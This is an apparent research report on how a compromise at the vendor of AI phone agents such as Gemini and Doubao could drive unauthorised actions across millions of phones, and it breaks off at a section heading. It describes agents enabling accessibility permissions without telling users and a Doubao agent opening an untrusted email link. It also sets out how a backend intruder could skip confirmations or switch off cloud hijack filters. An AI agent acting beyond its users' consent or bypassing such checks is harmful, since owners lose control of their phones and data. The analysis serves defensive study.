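# The risk that one compromised vendor could control millions of agent-operated phones

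## Phone agents and the vendors that run them

A phone agent is an AI system that operates a phone's apps for its user. It reads the screen and taps, swipes and types much as a person would, so it can work in apps that weren't designed for it. The two best-documented examples in late 2026 are Gemini, from Google, and Doubao, from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok.

One vendor usually runs a given agent on every phone that has it. The phones the agent can operate are the vendor's fleet. A fleet-scale compromise is a single failure at the vendor that causes unauthorised actions on a large share of the fleet. An intruder in the vendor's systems, a dishonest employee or a faulty release could cause one. The potential harm depends on what the agent can do on a single phone, how much of its work the vendor's servers direct, and how many phones are in the fleet.

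### One task, step by step

Google's help page *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* gives "Book a ride to the airport" as an example request. The user speaks or types it to the Gemini app. If Gemini has a direct software link to the taxi service, which Google calls a "connected app", it uses that link instead of the screen. Otherwise it has to operate the taxi app through the screen, as the user would. It may first ask for missing details or show a plan for the user to confirm.

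According to Google's developer page *Android Computer Control*, the assistant next asks Android for a session, which can cover up to six apps. Android runs only one session at a time. The first time the assistant tries to use the taxi app, Android shows a dialog asking the user to allow it. Android then opens the app on a virtual display, a second screen that exists only in software, so the real screen stays free for the user.

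The assistant then begins a loop by taking a screenshot of the virtual display. An AI model receives the screenshot and the request, works out the next action, and returns a short output. *Control an Android Phone with Gemini 3.5 Flash Computer Use*, a guide for people who want to build their own agent, lists the actions a Gemini model can return, such as dragging from one point to another, pressing a key, going back, and waiting. Positions are given on a grid that runs from 0 to 999 in each direction, whatever the size of the screen, and local software converts them into pixels. On a screen 1,080 pixels wide and 2,400 high, the point (500, 900) is about 540 pixels from the left edge and 2,160 from the top.

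The phone carries out the action, and the taxi app opens the address field as it would if a person had touched the screen. *Blind Gods and Broken Screens* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of phone agents, points out that the app has no reliable way to tell the difference. The assistant then takes another screenshot, and the model decides what to type. Each round consists of one screenshot, one decision and one action, and a booking takes many rounds.

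Singh (2026), in *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, asked Gemini for Uber ride options to the airport and whether prices were unusually high. Gemini navigated the app as a person would and reported the fare for each type of car. It hands the checkout page to the user, who makes the final payment. Google says on its help page that Gemini may also stop and ask the user to take over for passwords and sign-ins, and that it aims to ask before messaging a driver, but warns that it could still complete a purchase without permission. These pauses occur when the agent is working as Google intends. Whether they would still occur if an intruder compromised the vendor depends on whether each check runs on the phone or on a server.

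The phone captures the screen and performs the taps, because the apps are there. The model that chooses the actions usually runs on the vendor's servers, since the most capable models are too large for a phone. These servers, called the cloud backend, receive screen content and send actions back. Zou and colleagues describe modern agents as hybrids that keep part of a task's state on the phone and a fuller version in the cloud. Lv, Li and Zheng report in *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent* that ByteDance's Doubao team has promised not to store screen content in the cloud for training. That promise does not rule out sending the content to the cloud.

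Servers can also determine which phones get the agent. Singh had an eligible phone with the latest update but found no setting to turn the feature on. The only way to find out whether Google had enabled it was to ask Gemini to do something.

### How an agent gets power over other apps

Android normally keeps apps apart, so a game cannot read a banking app's screen or press its buttons. A phone agent needs an exception, which the user or the company that builds the phone's software can grant.

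A user can let an agent read the screen and act in other apps by switching on an accessibility service, an Android feature for disabled people. Developers can build agents this way without a deal with a phone maker. According to Zou and colleagues, the well-known agents AutoGLM and Mobile-Agent use either accessibility services or Android's debugging connection for programmers.

The user's approval is meant to be the safeguard, but it did not work well in a Chinese study described in *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026). The Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute examined six smartphones with AI agents and found that the agents enabled accessibility permissions without notifying users. The agents could then see bank card passwords and chat logs, and could click and swipe. Some phones switched the permission off after the task, while others switched it on to hail a taxi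 through the Didi app and left it on.

The other way for an agent to control a phone is through a signature permission, which Android gives only to software signed with a particular key, usually the phone maker's. An ordinary app from an app store cannot obtain one, even if the user agrees. The most important for phone agents is `INJECT_EVENTS`, which lets software create taps and key presses that other apps accept as real. ByteDance's assistant had this permission on its first phone, the Nubia M153 from the Chinese manufacturer ZTE. One technician told Lv and colleagues that the assistant was in effect part of the operating system. In response to the criticism, ByteDance's team said that no hacking was involved, that the assistant needs the user's authorisation before it can use the permission, and that it does not act for the user in payments or identity checks.

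`INJECT_EVENTS` was one of many. Zou and colleagues list the critical permissions of three components of Doubao's phone assistant:

| Component | Permission | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kernel | `SYSTEM_ALERT_WINDOW` | Drawing windows on top of other apps |
| AI Kernel | `READ_EXTERNAL_STORAGE` | Reading files in shared storage, such as photos and downloads |
| Assistant | `RECORD_AUDIO` | Using the microphone |
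| Assistant | `READ_SECURE_SETTINGS` | Reading protected system settings |
| Assistant | `QUERY_ALL_PACKAGES` | Seeing every app on the phone |
| AutoAction | `READ_FRAME_BUFFER` | Copying the picture on the screen |
| AutoAction | `CAPTURE_SECURE_VIDEO_OUTPUT` | Capturing screens that apps have closed to screenshots |
| AutoAction | `INJECT_EVENTS` | Sending taps, swipes and key presses to any app |
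| AutoAction | `REAL_GET_TASKS`, `REORDER_TASKS`, `REMOVE_TASKS` | Seeing which apps are running, bringing one to the front, closing one |

Doubao's AutoAction component makes it a phone agent, unlike the many ordinary apps that can also use the microphone or read stored photos. AutoAction repeatedly takes screenshots using the `READ_FRAME_BUFFER` permission and acts on them using `INJECT_EVENTS`, although press reports often credit `INJECT_EVENTS` with both. It can also open apps on a virtual display, so it can work in an app while the owner looks at something else.

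Zou and colleagues conclude from this list that "a compromised agent essentially implies complete device take over". In their own tests, the agent was less powerful than that. Doubao could not see screens that apps had closed to screenshots, even though `CAPTURE_SECURE_VIDEO_OUTPUT` exists for such screens. It also refused to transfer money or delete email. Permissions set the outer limit of what software can do, and the tests show what ByteDance's release did within that limit. Because the researchers tested the product from outside, their results do not settle whether Android or ByteDance's own code blocked the protected screens. The difference matters for a fleet-scale compromise because someone who controlled ByteDance's software could remove a restraint from that software, but would find it much harder to remove one from Android.

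The analysis dates from February 2026, so it describes the preview version of the assistant. The consumer version, which ByteDance released in September, still works by taking screenshots and simulating taps, according to *豆包手机二代”落地* (2026), a report in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻.

Google built a narrower permission for the same purpose. `ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL` gives an app access to the session system through which Gemini books a taxi, and Android grants it only to apps whose signing certificate is on a list inside the operating system, as Android Authority reported. On a Pixel 10 with a test version of Android, 9to5Google found that only Google's own app could use it. The phone's owner could choose "Always allow", "Ask every time" (the default) or "Don't allow". Google's *Android’s Agentic Future* adds that Gemini starts automating a task only when the user tells it to, and can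 reach only the apps the user has allowed.

### Fleets in late 2026

A count of phones can mean phones sold, phones on which the vendor offers the agent, or phones whose owners have switched the agent on. The last number is the smallest and the hardest to find.

The first phone in Doubao's fleet, the M153, went on sale to developers and people in the industry on 1 December 2025 at 3,499 yuan (about $495) and sold out. Supply-chain sources put the run at about 30,000 phones and described it as a market test, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly developing second gen AI phone for 2026* (2025). WeChat and several banking apps soon blocked the agent, though WeChat said it had taken no specific measure against it.

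The successor, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, went on sale on 16 September 2026. TechNode's *Nubia NaviX Ultra, the second-generation Doubao Phone, launches from RMB 5,999* (2026) calls it the first mass-market phone with the consumer version of the assistant. No unit sales are public, only figures for reservations, stock and production. ifeng's *新一代豆包手机助手开售，AI时代的robots协议也来了* (2026) reports that Nubia's store on the shopping site JD took more than 386,000 reservations before the launch. DoNews' *第二代豆包手机开售，智能体手机到了交卷时间* (2026) puts the stock at about 200,000 phones. In Huxiu's *「豆包二代手机」幕后* (2026), a former ByteDance employee put the first production run at 300,000 to 500,000.

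Nubia itself announced only that sales passed 100 million yuan in the first second, according to DoNews' *努比亚：NaviX UItra手机现货开售，销售额一秒破亿*. At the phone's highest price, 7,499 yuan, that is a little over 13,000 phones.

Even the largest of these figures puts Doubao's fleet at around half a million phones. The Doubao chat app has 382 million monthly users, according to Huxiu's *5999元买AI智能体，二代豆包手机值不值？* (2026), but a chat app from an app store does not come with the permissions in the table above. On the NaviX Ultra, too, ByteDance offers phone operation only as a beta feature, according to Ma's *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* (2026).

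Gemini's fleet is harder to estimate and almost certainly larger. Google started task automation in March 2026 with six apps and still limits the agent to a list of apps. As of June, adults in the United States could use the feature on a Pixel 10, Pixel 10 Pro, Pixel 10 Pro XL or Samsung Galaxy S26, while adults in South Korea could use it only on the Galaxy S26. Over the summer, Google brought Gemini Intelligence, the package that includes task automation, to the Pixel 11 and to Samsung's Fold8 and Flip8 folding phones, according to Newsroom America's *Gemini Intelligence Expands to Motorola and Pixel 10, Adds Prompt-Built Widgets* (2026).

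On 10 November Google extended the package to the Pixel 10 series and to a first Motorola phone, the Signature 27, according to *Gemini Intelligence* (Thirumalai, 2026), a post on the company's blog. American customers could pre-order the Motorola from 19 November. Task automation spread to the United Kingdom, India and Japan at the same time. Keverenge (2026) notes in *Google expands Gemini Intelligence and Proactive Gemini Actions with November Pixel Drop* that Pixel 10 phones still do not qualify in South Korea.

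Google has not published how many phones are eligible or how many have the permission turned on. Samsung's flagship phones normally sell in the millions every year, so there are very probably millions of eligible phones. How many owners use the agent is unknown. The agent does nothing on an eligible phone until the owner asks for a task and approves the request, and Singh had to give approval again for each new app.

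| Agent and phones | Phones made or sold | Phones eligible | Agent switched on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao on the M153 | About 30,000 (TechNode) | Same as sold | No public figure |
| Doubao on the NaviX Ultra | No official count; stock of about 200,000 (DoNews) or a first run of 300,000–500,000 (Huxiu) | Same as sold | No public figure |
| Gemini on Pixel, Samsung and Motorola phones | No public figure for the models and countries concerned | No public figure; probably millions | No public figure |

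Personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots act mostly through accounts their users connect, so their user numbers do not measure how many phones the agents control.

### Who holds which role

Five parties are involved in a phone agent. The agent vendor runs the service, and the model provider supplies the AI model that picks the actions. The phone maker builds the device and decides what comes installed on it. The operating-system maker sets the permission rules, and the app store distributes apps and their updates. One company can fill several of these roles.

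On a Pixel, Google makes the phone and supplies the operating system, the agent, the model and the main app store. On a Galaxy S26, Samsung makes the phone and adapts Google's Android to it, while Google supplies the agent, the model and the main app store.

Control of the Doubao phones is more divided. ByteDance led the work on the M153's assistant, and ZTE's Nubia brand designed and made the hardware, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s first Doubao assisted AI phone sells out at $495* (2025). The second generation keeps this division, according to supply-chain sources cited in 严's *二代豆包手机有何变化？* (2026). However, Huxiu found that China's internet regulator registered the NaviX Ultra's on-device model to a company that ZTE wholly owns. The phones also lack Google's services, which China blocks, so Chinese phone makers run their own app stores and system services on top of Android's open-source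 code, as Sacks explains. In practice, ZTE has to build the permissions into the phone before ByteDance's assistant can use them, and either company could in principle withdraw its part, whereas a Pixel doesn't depend on a second company in this way.

Huawei is closer to Google in using its own chips, AI model and operating system. Apple may be moving away from that approach in China. Huxiu cites a press report that an Alibaba model will supply some of Apple's AI features there.

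ByteDance says it does not plan to build phones and wants to put its assistant into other companies' devices. So far the large manufacturers have mostly preferred their own models, and talks with Honor, Samsung and OPPO ended without a deal, according to Huxiu. If more of them adopted the assistant, phones from rival brands would form a single fleet that relies on ByteDance's servers.

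## Why a shared vendor changes the size of the worst case

Someone who takes control of the company behind a phone agent may gain the use of every phone in its fleet, while a thief who steals a phone gains only that one. Even if such takeovers are so rare that the average number of victims per year stays the same, the worst year has far more victims.

### What counts as a fleet-scale compromise

Whether a single failure at a vendor is a fleet-scale compromise depends on the meaning of "unauthorised" actions and a "large share" of the fleet. An action is unauthorised if the phone's owner neither asked for it nor approved it, even if the vendor's managers or a government approved it. "Large share" has no natural cut-off, and an incident affecting a smaller share can still be serious. One per cent of a fleet of ten million is 100,000 phones, more than three times the reported production run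 of the first Doubao phone.

The definition excludes a malicious message that hijacks one phone. Zou and colleagues asked Doubao to check a recently received email. The agent tried to open a link in the email without checking where it led. When the link did not open in the mail app, the agent copied the address into a browser and opened it there. An attacker could exploit this behaviour without access to ByteDance's servers, but would gain control of only one phone.

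A single malicious message that works on every phone with the same agent is harder to classify, but it is better treated as a separate danger from a compromised vendor. The phones share a model, so a trick that fools one will probably fool many. That makes it a common-cause failure, in which one event makes many devices fail together, and one could argue that the flaw in the model is itself a failure at the vendor. But the attacker still has to get the message to each phone and wait for the agent to read it. The vendor also still controls its servers and can filter the message or suspend the agent, while an intruder inside the vendor could block both remedies. The message could still produce losses of a similar size, especially if hijacked agents forwarded it to their owners' contacts.

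An outage is also a common-cause failure, but it is not a compromise because it causes no unauthorised actions. A faulty release is an outage if it only stops phones from working, as CrowdStrike's security update did to Windows computers in July 2024. If it instead makes the agent order everything twice or skip the owner's confirmation, it is a fleet-scale compromise even with no attacker, because the definition does not require intent to harm.

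Suppose instead that a government orders the vendor to search the messages on every phone, and the vendor's staff carry out the order exactly. This counts as a compromise because the owners did not authorise the search, and the vendor no longer keeps the agent to its owners' instructions. A lawful order is legally different from a break-in, but the phone receives the same kind of command from a court as from an intruder, so a technical defence has to treat the two alike. An order to search one suspect's phone uses the same power but is not fleet-scale.

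Misuse by the vendor itself counts for the same reason. If owners ask for one product and the vendor makes the agent buy another, the purchases are unauthorised, even if the terms of service allow them. The case is weaker when the owner leaves the choice open. If the owner says "order me a coffee" and the agent chooses a shop that pays the vendor, there is a conflict of interest, but the agent has done what the owner asked.

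### The argument in four premises

The argument that a fleet-scale compromise could happen has four premises:

1. One party can cause actions on every phone in the fleet.
2. Someone can take that power or misuse it.
3. The misuse can reach many phones before anyone stops it.
4. Nothing outside the vendor's control would refuse the actions.

If all four conditions are true of a fleet, a fleet-scale compromise is possible, though we can't tell from this argument how likely it is. A defence works by making at least one of the conditions false.

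Agents built into the phone's system software come closest to giving one party such reach. Besides Doubao, Zou and colleagues name Honor's YOYO as one. The vendor's reach would be smaller if the agent could act only after the owner asked for a task, as Google says is the case with Gemini, and if something other than the vendor's servers enforced that rule. An intruder would then have to interfere with tasks already under way. Few phones may be running a task at any given moment, but over a week the intruder could still reach a large share of the fleet.

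No vendor can prove that its power to command the phones is safe from theft and misuse, because a stolen password, dishonest employee or programming error might produce a command that the phones accept. A vendor can make this less likely, for example by requiring several employees to approve a change.

Whether the misuse reaches many phones depends on how fast it spreads and how soon someone notices. A vendor can slow it by sending changes to a few phones first, or by capping the number of commands its servers issue in an hour. Neither measure helps if the intruder can switch it off.

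Some refusals already come from outside the vendor. Chinese banking apps blocked Doubao soon after its launch, and ByteDance could not overrule them. On a Pixel, Android's permission dialogs are separate from the Gemini app, but Google controls both, so an intruder who gained access to Google's Android release process could remove the dialogs. ZTE builds the NaviX Ultra's software, so a check that ZTE controlled could survive an intrusion at ByteDance.

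Each premise can also be only partly true, in which case the effects of the protections multiply. In a hypothetical fleet of ten million phones, a tenth of the owners might start a task during the attack. If the intruder reaches half of those phones before the vendor reacts, and checks on the phone stop the action on half of those reached, the attack succeeds on 250,000 phones. The three imperfect defences prevent 97.5% of the possible damage, provided the intruder cannot disable them all at once.

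### How correlation changes the loss

To compare many separate failures with one shared failure, let N be the number of phones, p the probability that any given phone is compromised in a year, and r the correlation between compromises of any two phones. The value of r is 0 if phones are compromised independently and 1 if they are always compromised together.

The average number of compromised phones per year is Np, whatever the correlation. The variance, which measures how widely the number swings around that average, does depend on it. Each phone adds p(1 − p) to the variance. Each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of phones adds another r × p(1 − p). The sum is:

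Variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and it is easier to interpret because it is measured in phones. The table uses illustrative values of N = 10 million and p = 0.001. All the inputs in the calculations that follow are also illustrative. No vendor has published figures from which to estimate p.

| Correlation between phones (r) | Average compromised per year | Standard deviation |
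|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10,000 | About 100 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | About 3,200 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | About 32,000 |
| 1 (all fail together) | 10,000 | About 316,000 |

If the phones fail independently, between 9,700 and 10,300 are compromised in almost every year. If they all fail together, none are compromised in 999 years out of 1,000, and all ten million are compromised in the remaining year. The standard deviation in this second case is 316,000, which measures how unpredictable the loss is, but no year has a loss close to that size.

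Even a very small correlation matters, because the formula multiplies r by nearly the total number of phones. At r = 0.0001, two randomly chosen phones look practically independent, but the standard deviation is 32 times what it would be if all the phones were independent.

Theft and ordinary scams strike the phones in a fleet more or less separately, while an intrusion at the vendor could strike all of them. Bohme and Kataria (2006), in *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance*, likewise found that worms and viruses cause highly correlated failures but other kinds of computer risk do not. Even a long and reassuring record of ordinary incidents at a vendor therefore contains little information about the rare event that would affect everyone.

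The correlation hardly matters to an individual owner, whose chance of being a victim is one in 1,000 either way. It matters to anyone who must deal with all the victims at once, such as a bank reversing fraudulent payments or an insurer covering them. *Modeling and pricing cyber insurance* uses the term "idiosyncratic" for losses that strike policyholders independently. Classical actuarial methods work well for large pools of these losses, but badly when the whole pool claims in the same week.

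Insurers already worry about AI agents for this reason. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring agent, but not an upstream failure that caused a thousand losses at once, according to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*. The insurer Chubb has agreed to cover some AI incidents but excludes events that could affect many customers simultaneously. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, describes a report from AIUC, a company that sells insurance for AI agents. It includes a scenario, not a forecast, in which a severe AI event causes about $100 billion in direct losses. Exclusions like Chubb's are better evidence of concern, because insurers give up business by writing them.

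### Whether more vendors would help

One remedy is to divide the phones among several vendors. Suppose five independent vendors run two million phones each, and all of a vendor's phones fail together. If each vendor is as safe as the single vendor was, the average loss stays at 10,000 phones a year, but the standard deviation falls from about 316,000 to about 141,000. In general, the standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of vendors.

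But smaller vendors may be less safe. A large company can afford a security team that a start-up cannot, and Rabbit, which makes the R1 pocket assistant, is one small vendor with weak security. If each of the five vendors is five times as likely to fail as a single large one, splitting the phones among them no longer reduces the standard deviation of the loss, and the average loss is five times higher.

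| Arrangement | Average loss per year | Standard deviation | Chance that at least one vendor fails in a year | Chance of losing all ten million phones in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vendor, p = 0.001 | 10,000 | About 316,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Five vendors, p = 0.001 each | 10,000 | About 141,000 | About 1 in 200 | 1 in 1,000 trillion |
| Five vendors, p = 0.005 each | 50,000 | About 315,000 | About 1 in 40 | About 1 in 320 billion |

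In the last two rows, the chance of losing all ten million phones at once is practically zero. But with five weaker vendors, one of them would lose two million phones about once in 40 years. That makes about 25 such losses over 1,000 years, compared with one loss of ten million phones with the single vendor. The five vendors are an improvement only if the one large loss would do more harm than the 25 smaller ones combined. That could be true if banks and insurers can cope with the loss of two million phones but not ten million.

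A vendor with ten million phones is also a more attractive target than one with two million. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a blog on technology policy, used the term "monoculture penalty" for the extra risk that a popular product carries, partly because attackers prefer widely used targets. Dividing the fleet among more vendors might therefore lower p for each one, but it would also spread security staff more thinly. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger for phone agents.

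The calculation also assumes that the vendors fail independently, which is reasonable for accidents but much less so for attacks. Cowan (2003) explained the difference in *Heterogeneity as a form of obscurity, and its usefulness*. Random faults are unlikely to strike two different systems at once, but an intelligent adversary can defeat both with roughly twice the effort. A government able to break into one agent vendor could probably attempt all five, so the tiny probabilities in the last column are no reassurance against a determined attacker.

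### The software-monoculture debate

Security specialists debated much the same question in the early 2000s, when nearly all personal computers ran Microsoft Windows. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) compared this reliance on one system to a farming monoculture, in which every plant is vulnerable to the same disease. They cited an estimate that Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002.

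"CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" bases its central argument on the difference between redundancy and diversity. Redundancy means keeping spares, which works well against random faults but does little when one attack can reach every machine, because the spares have the same weakness. Protection then has to come from diversity, which means using different kinds of system, much as farmers grow more than one crop. The paper is mainly concerned with "cascade failure", in which each infected computer infects others, as happened with the NIMDA and Slammer worms. It proposes that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a government or a critical industry, and its comments are meant to apply to any company as dominant as Microsoft.

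The report's publisher was a trade group closely associated with Microsoft's main competitors, as RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) pointed out, although the group said that the authors had reached their conclusions independently. Dan Geer, the lead author, said he lost his job at @Stake, a security firm that did business with Microsoft, because of the paper. Both companies denied that Microsoft had played any part in his departure, according to *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture* (Fisher, 2004).

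Aucsmith (2003), in *Monocultures are hard to find in practice*, replied that the monoculture hardly existed, and questioned what it meant for computers to run "essentially the same software" when their versions and settings varied so much. Geer (2004), in *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security*, answered that the machines need not be identical. It is enough for the proportion that share a vulnerability to pass a critical threshold, which people may recognise only after crossing it.

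Critics also objected to the cost of diversity. Geer and Aucsmith (2003) debated whether it was worth paying for in *Monoculture*, an exchange of short essays. Aucsmith gave the example of an airline, which standardises its fleet because uniform aircraft are cheaper to buy and maintain, rather than buying as many types as possible in case a design defect grounds one of them.

Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, debated Geer at a conference in June 2004 and focused on diversification as a remedy. According to *Monoculture Debate*, an account from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, he argued that splitting the market evenly between two operating systems would achieve little because attackers would learn to attack both. Slammer had caused great disruption while infecting less than 0.2% of the machines on the internet. Fisher reported Charney's conclusion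 that if so few computers could do so much damage, the world would have to diversify "not into two but into millions".

The arithmetic for phone agents partly supports Charney. Ten vendors would still leave a standard deviation of about 100,000 phones, and it would take ten million vendors, one for each phone, to bring it down to 100. But with only five vendors, the largest possible loss from a single failure would already be two million phones instead of ten million.

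How much it helps to divide phones among several vendors depends on the kind of harm. A reader of the Princeton account argued that three equally popular operating systems would give attackers three chances to find a flaw, and that any one of the three would supply enough computers to flood the internet. The author agreed that a little diversity might increase that danger, but thought it would reduce the damage from an attack that erased hard disks. The same tradeoff applies to phone agents. If an attacker empties bank accounts, the harm grows with the number of phones, so dividing them among vendors limits it. If the attacker needs only a few hundred thousand phones to overwhelm a service with calls, compromising any one of the five vendors is enough, and the chance that at least one is compromised is about five times the chance for a single vendor.

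Bruce Schneier, a co-author of the 2003 paper, later had doubts of his own. Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, still considered monoculture dangerous but found three flaws in the original analysis:

- Computers with the same operating system differ in their firewalls, updates and antivirus software. The Storm worm infected at most ten million of more than a billion possible victims.
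- Diversity is expensive, and one system that experts have locked down is far more secure than two that less expert staff have set up.
- Two or three systems are "little better than one", and a mixed network has more kinds of component for an attacker to try.

The variety that protected most computers from Storm offers less protection to agent-operated phones, because a worm has to find a weakness in each machine, while the agent vendor's commands are meant to work on every phone, whatever its settings. The objection about expertise is much stronger, and it is the best argument for a single well-defended vendor.

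*Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), the report of a workshop for the US Air Force, helps to show when the objection about mixed networks holds. A monoculture is a good defence against attacks on badly configured machines, because experts can prepare one configuration with care, but it amplifies attacks on flaws in the software itself. Diversity can make matters worse where machines trust one another, because an intruder can enter through the weakest machine and move on to the rest.

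Phones with different agents do not normally trust one another in this way, so a break-in at one vendor should not expose the other vendors' phones. This protection requires different phones to depend on different vendors. If every phone ran all five vendors' agents, each with full power over the phone's apps, a break-in at any one vendor could compromise all ten million phones, and each phone's risk would be about five times as high as with one agent.

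Later research has not settled whether software diversity improves security in general. *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security* (2013) cites two studies that found statistically significant security benefits in environments with very diverse software. In *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021), Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues simulated attacks on whole networks and found that diversity did not always improve security. The result depended on how vulnerable each program was. The two findings are compatible, and the second agrees with the calculation for five weaker vendors.

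A phone agent today differs from Windows in 2003 in a more basic way, because its vendor combines two risks to a whole nation that Geer separated in his exchange with Aucsmith. One was an attack on something unique and essential, such as an airport's approach radar, and his answer was to spend enough money on defending it. The other was cascade failure, and his answer was diversity. The vendor's servers are a single target that a company can protect, but a compromise there could spread as widely as a worm without any phone having to infect another. Geer's reasoning therefore supports both strong protection at the vendor and a choice of vendors.

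### Brands are not independent vendors

Phones from different brands may depend on the same agent vendor. Gemini can operate phones from Google, Samsung and Motorola, so a single compromise of Gemini could affect phones from all three. Agents from different vendors may also rely on the same model provider.

In the monoculture debate, Geer described how almost the entire world had come to depend on one compiler for ASN.1, a complicated standard for describing the messages that network equipment exchanges. Products from competing manufacturers could share a flaw because they shared that code. Bradner (2004) wrote that an organisation using operating systems from ten vendors would have only about 10% of its machines at risk from one flaw, provided the vendors did not share code. He doubted that anyone could find more than three such vendors. Bolivar reports in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic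 risk from AI model failures* that the reinsurance broker has since warned that flaws in a widely used AI model could cause losses in many industries at once.

A shared provider can undo much of the benefit of having five vendors. Suppose each vendor still has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing in a year, but half of that risk comes from a model provider that all five use. The average loss remains 10,000 phones, but the standard deviation rises from about 141,000 to about 245,000. The chance of losing all ten million phones in a year rises from almost zero to about one in 2,000, which is half the chance with a single vendor.

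How much of the risk is shared depends on where the model runs. If a vendor sends each screenshot to the model provider's servers and carries out whatever action comes back, an intruder at the provider can immediately change what the phones do. If the vendor runs its own copy of the model, the same intruder would have to tamper with a new version and wait for the vendor to install it.

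## The cloud backend as a way to command phones

An intruder in a phone agent's cloud backend could command phones without breaking into them, because a phone running a task takes a new instruction from the backend every few seconds. Sohu Tech Products' *Inside the AI Phone* summarises a Chinese video creator's teardown of the first Doubao phone. Every three to five seconds during a task, the phone sent a picture of about 250 kilobytes to a ByteDance server. The server returned a command of about one kilobyte for one of seven actions, such as opening an app, tapping, typing or swiping.

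Normally ByteDance's model chooses the action. If an intruder chose it instead, the phone would receive a command that looks the same. How much harm the intruder could do depends on when the phone accepts such commands.

### Three session designs

A vendor can limit the phone to user-started sessions, so that it accepts actions only during a task its owner has begun. The vendor can allow server-started sessions, which the backend opens for purposes such as running a task the owner scheduled. Or the vendor can allow direct commands, such as an order to install an app or upload a file, which the phone carries out without screenshots or a model.

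| Design | What the phone checks | Reading screens | Altering a running task | Starting new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-started sessions | That its owner asked for a task | During the owner's tasks | Yes | No |
| Server-started sessions | That the request comes from the vendor, and that the owner has allowed the agent | Whenever the phone is online | Yes | Yes, one screen at a time |
| Direct commands | That the command comes from the vendor | Whenever the phone is online, if a command for it exists | Yes | Yes, without a model |

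If only the owner can start a session, the intruder has to wait for one. When the owner asks for a taxi, the intruder can read each screenshot and send the car to another address, or make the agent leave the taxi app and open the owner's messages. The phone could prevent the agent from opening the messages by confining the session to certain apps. The owner may not notice the intrusion, because the agent can work on a virtual display in the background. A vendor's promise not to store screenshots does not protect the owner, because the intruder can copy them as they arrive.

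This design protects owners less as tasks get longer. According to 爱范儿's *新“豆包手机”发布，手机终于要自己干活了* (2026), the owner of the new Doubao phone can press a button and give the assistant a task to keep working on. An agent that runs all week on one request gives an intruder nearly the same access as an agent that the server can start.

If the server can start sessions, an intruder doesn't have to wait for the owner to start one. The phone can check that the request comes from the vendor and that the owner once gave the agent permission, but both checks would still pass during a break-in. The intruder could open a session at three in the morning and look through any app the agent can reach. The agent still acts through the screen, so a banking app that asks for a fingerprint could block it. The intruder would also need the model for most of the work, because apps differ from phone to phone and a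 fixed series of taps would often fail.

Direct commands avoid both obstacles if they act on the phone's system rather than through an app. Companies manage employees' phones this way with remote-management tools, the kind of software involved in the attack on the medical-technology company Stryker. One vendor can also use different designs for different services. For example, its agent might accept only sessions that the user starts, while its update service accepts direct commands. An intruder would look for the more powerful of the two.

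### What Google and ByteDance have disclosed

Google says users start Gemini's sessions and can watch a task live, stop it from a notification or take over. Google also limits how many of these tasks a person can request each day, but it does not say whether the phone or a server enforces the limit. If a server does, an intruder could lift it.

Google has not disclosed whether its servers could make the Google app start a session that nobody requested. Android checks that the app has permission to automate other apps, but Google does not describe any check by Android that the owner requested the task. If the owner has chosen "Ask every time", an unrequested session should bring up a dialog that the owner can refuse. An owner who has chosen "Always allow" would not see this dialog.

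ByteDance also said that the user has to trigger simulated taps and can interrupt them, according to DoNews. It made the statement in December 2025, after WeChat began logging out people who used the assistant.

The fullest account is ByteDance's security white paper, which the confidential-computing company Phala translated into English in *Doubao Phone* (2025). If the phone is locked, the assistant has to verify the user before it does anything sensitive. It asks for a second confirmation before six categories of high-risk operations, including financial transactions, changes to permissions and irreversible actions. ByteDance also says that the phone starts each request for cloud processing.

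All of this fits a user-started design, but ByteDance does not say which component enforces it. If the model on the server decides when to ask for confirmation, an intruder can skip that step. ByteDance also does not say whether AutoAction, the component that performs the taps, would reject an action that arrived without a request from the owner. Android does not check for such a request, because it grants `INJECT_EVENTS` to the software once, not for each task. The safeguard that filters the model's inputs and outputs for hijacking attempts does run in the cloud, so someone who controlled the backend could switch it off.

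The same uncertainty affects apps that have refused to let Doubao operate them. 凤凰网科技's *豆包手机助手推出GUI合作协议 支持第三方应用自主选择* (2026) describes a protocol under which an app can refuse all automation or only some of it, such as screenshots or simulated input. ByteDance keeps a list of apps that refuse entirely, and its assistant does not operate them. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026) reports that 151 apps, including WeChat, Alipay and Taobao, had refused by mid-October.

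A hostile commentary, 虎嗅网's *豆包手机，给大家留了30天冷静期* (2026), objects that the consumer version still has `INJECT_EVENTS`, so the refusals depend on ByteDance's self-restraint. It compares the assistant to a butler with a master key. For a break-in, the comparison is fair unless the list of refusals is stored where an intruder at ByteDance cannot edit it, and ByteDance has not said where it is stored.

Neither company has said whether its agent accepts direct commands. Google's servers do relay commands to Android phones for other purposes, such as when an owner uses a web browser to install an app or erase a lost phone.

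### Why encryption in transit does not help

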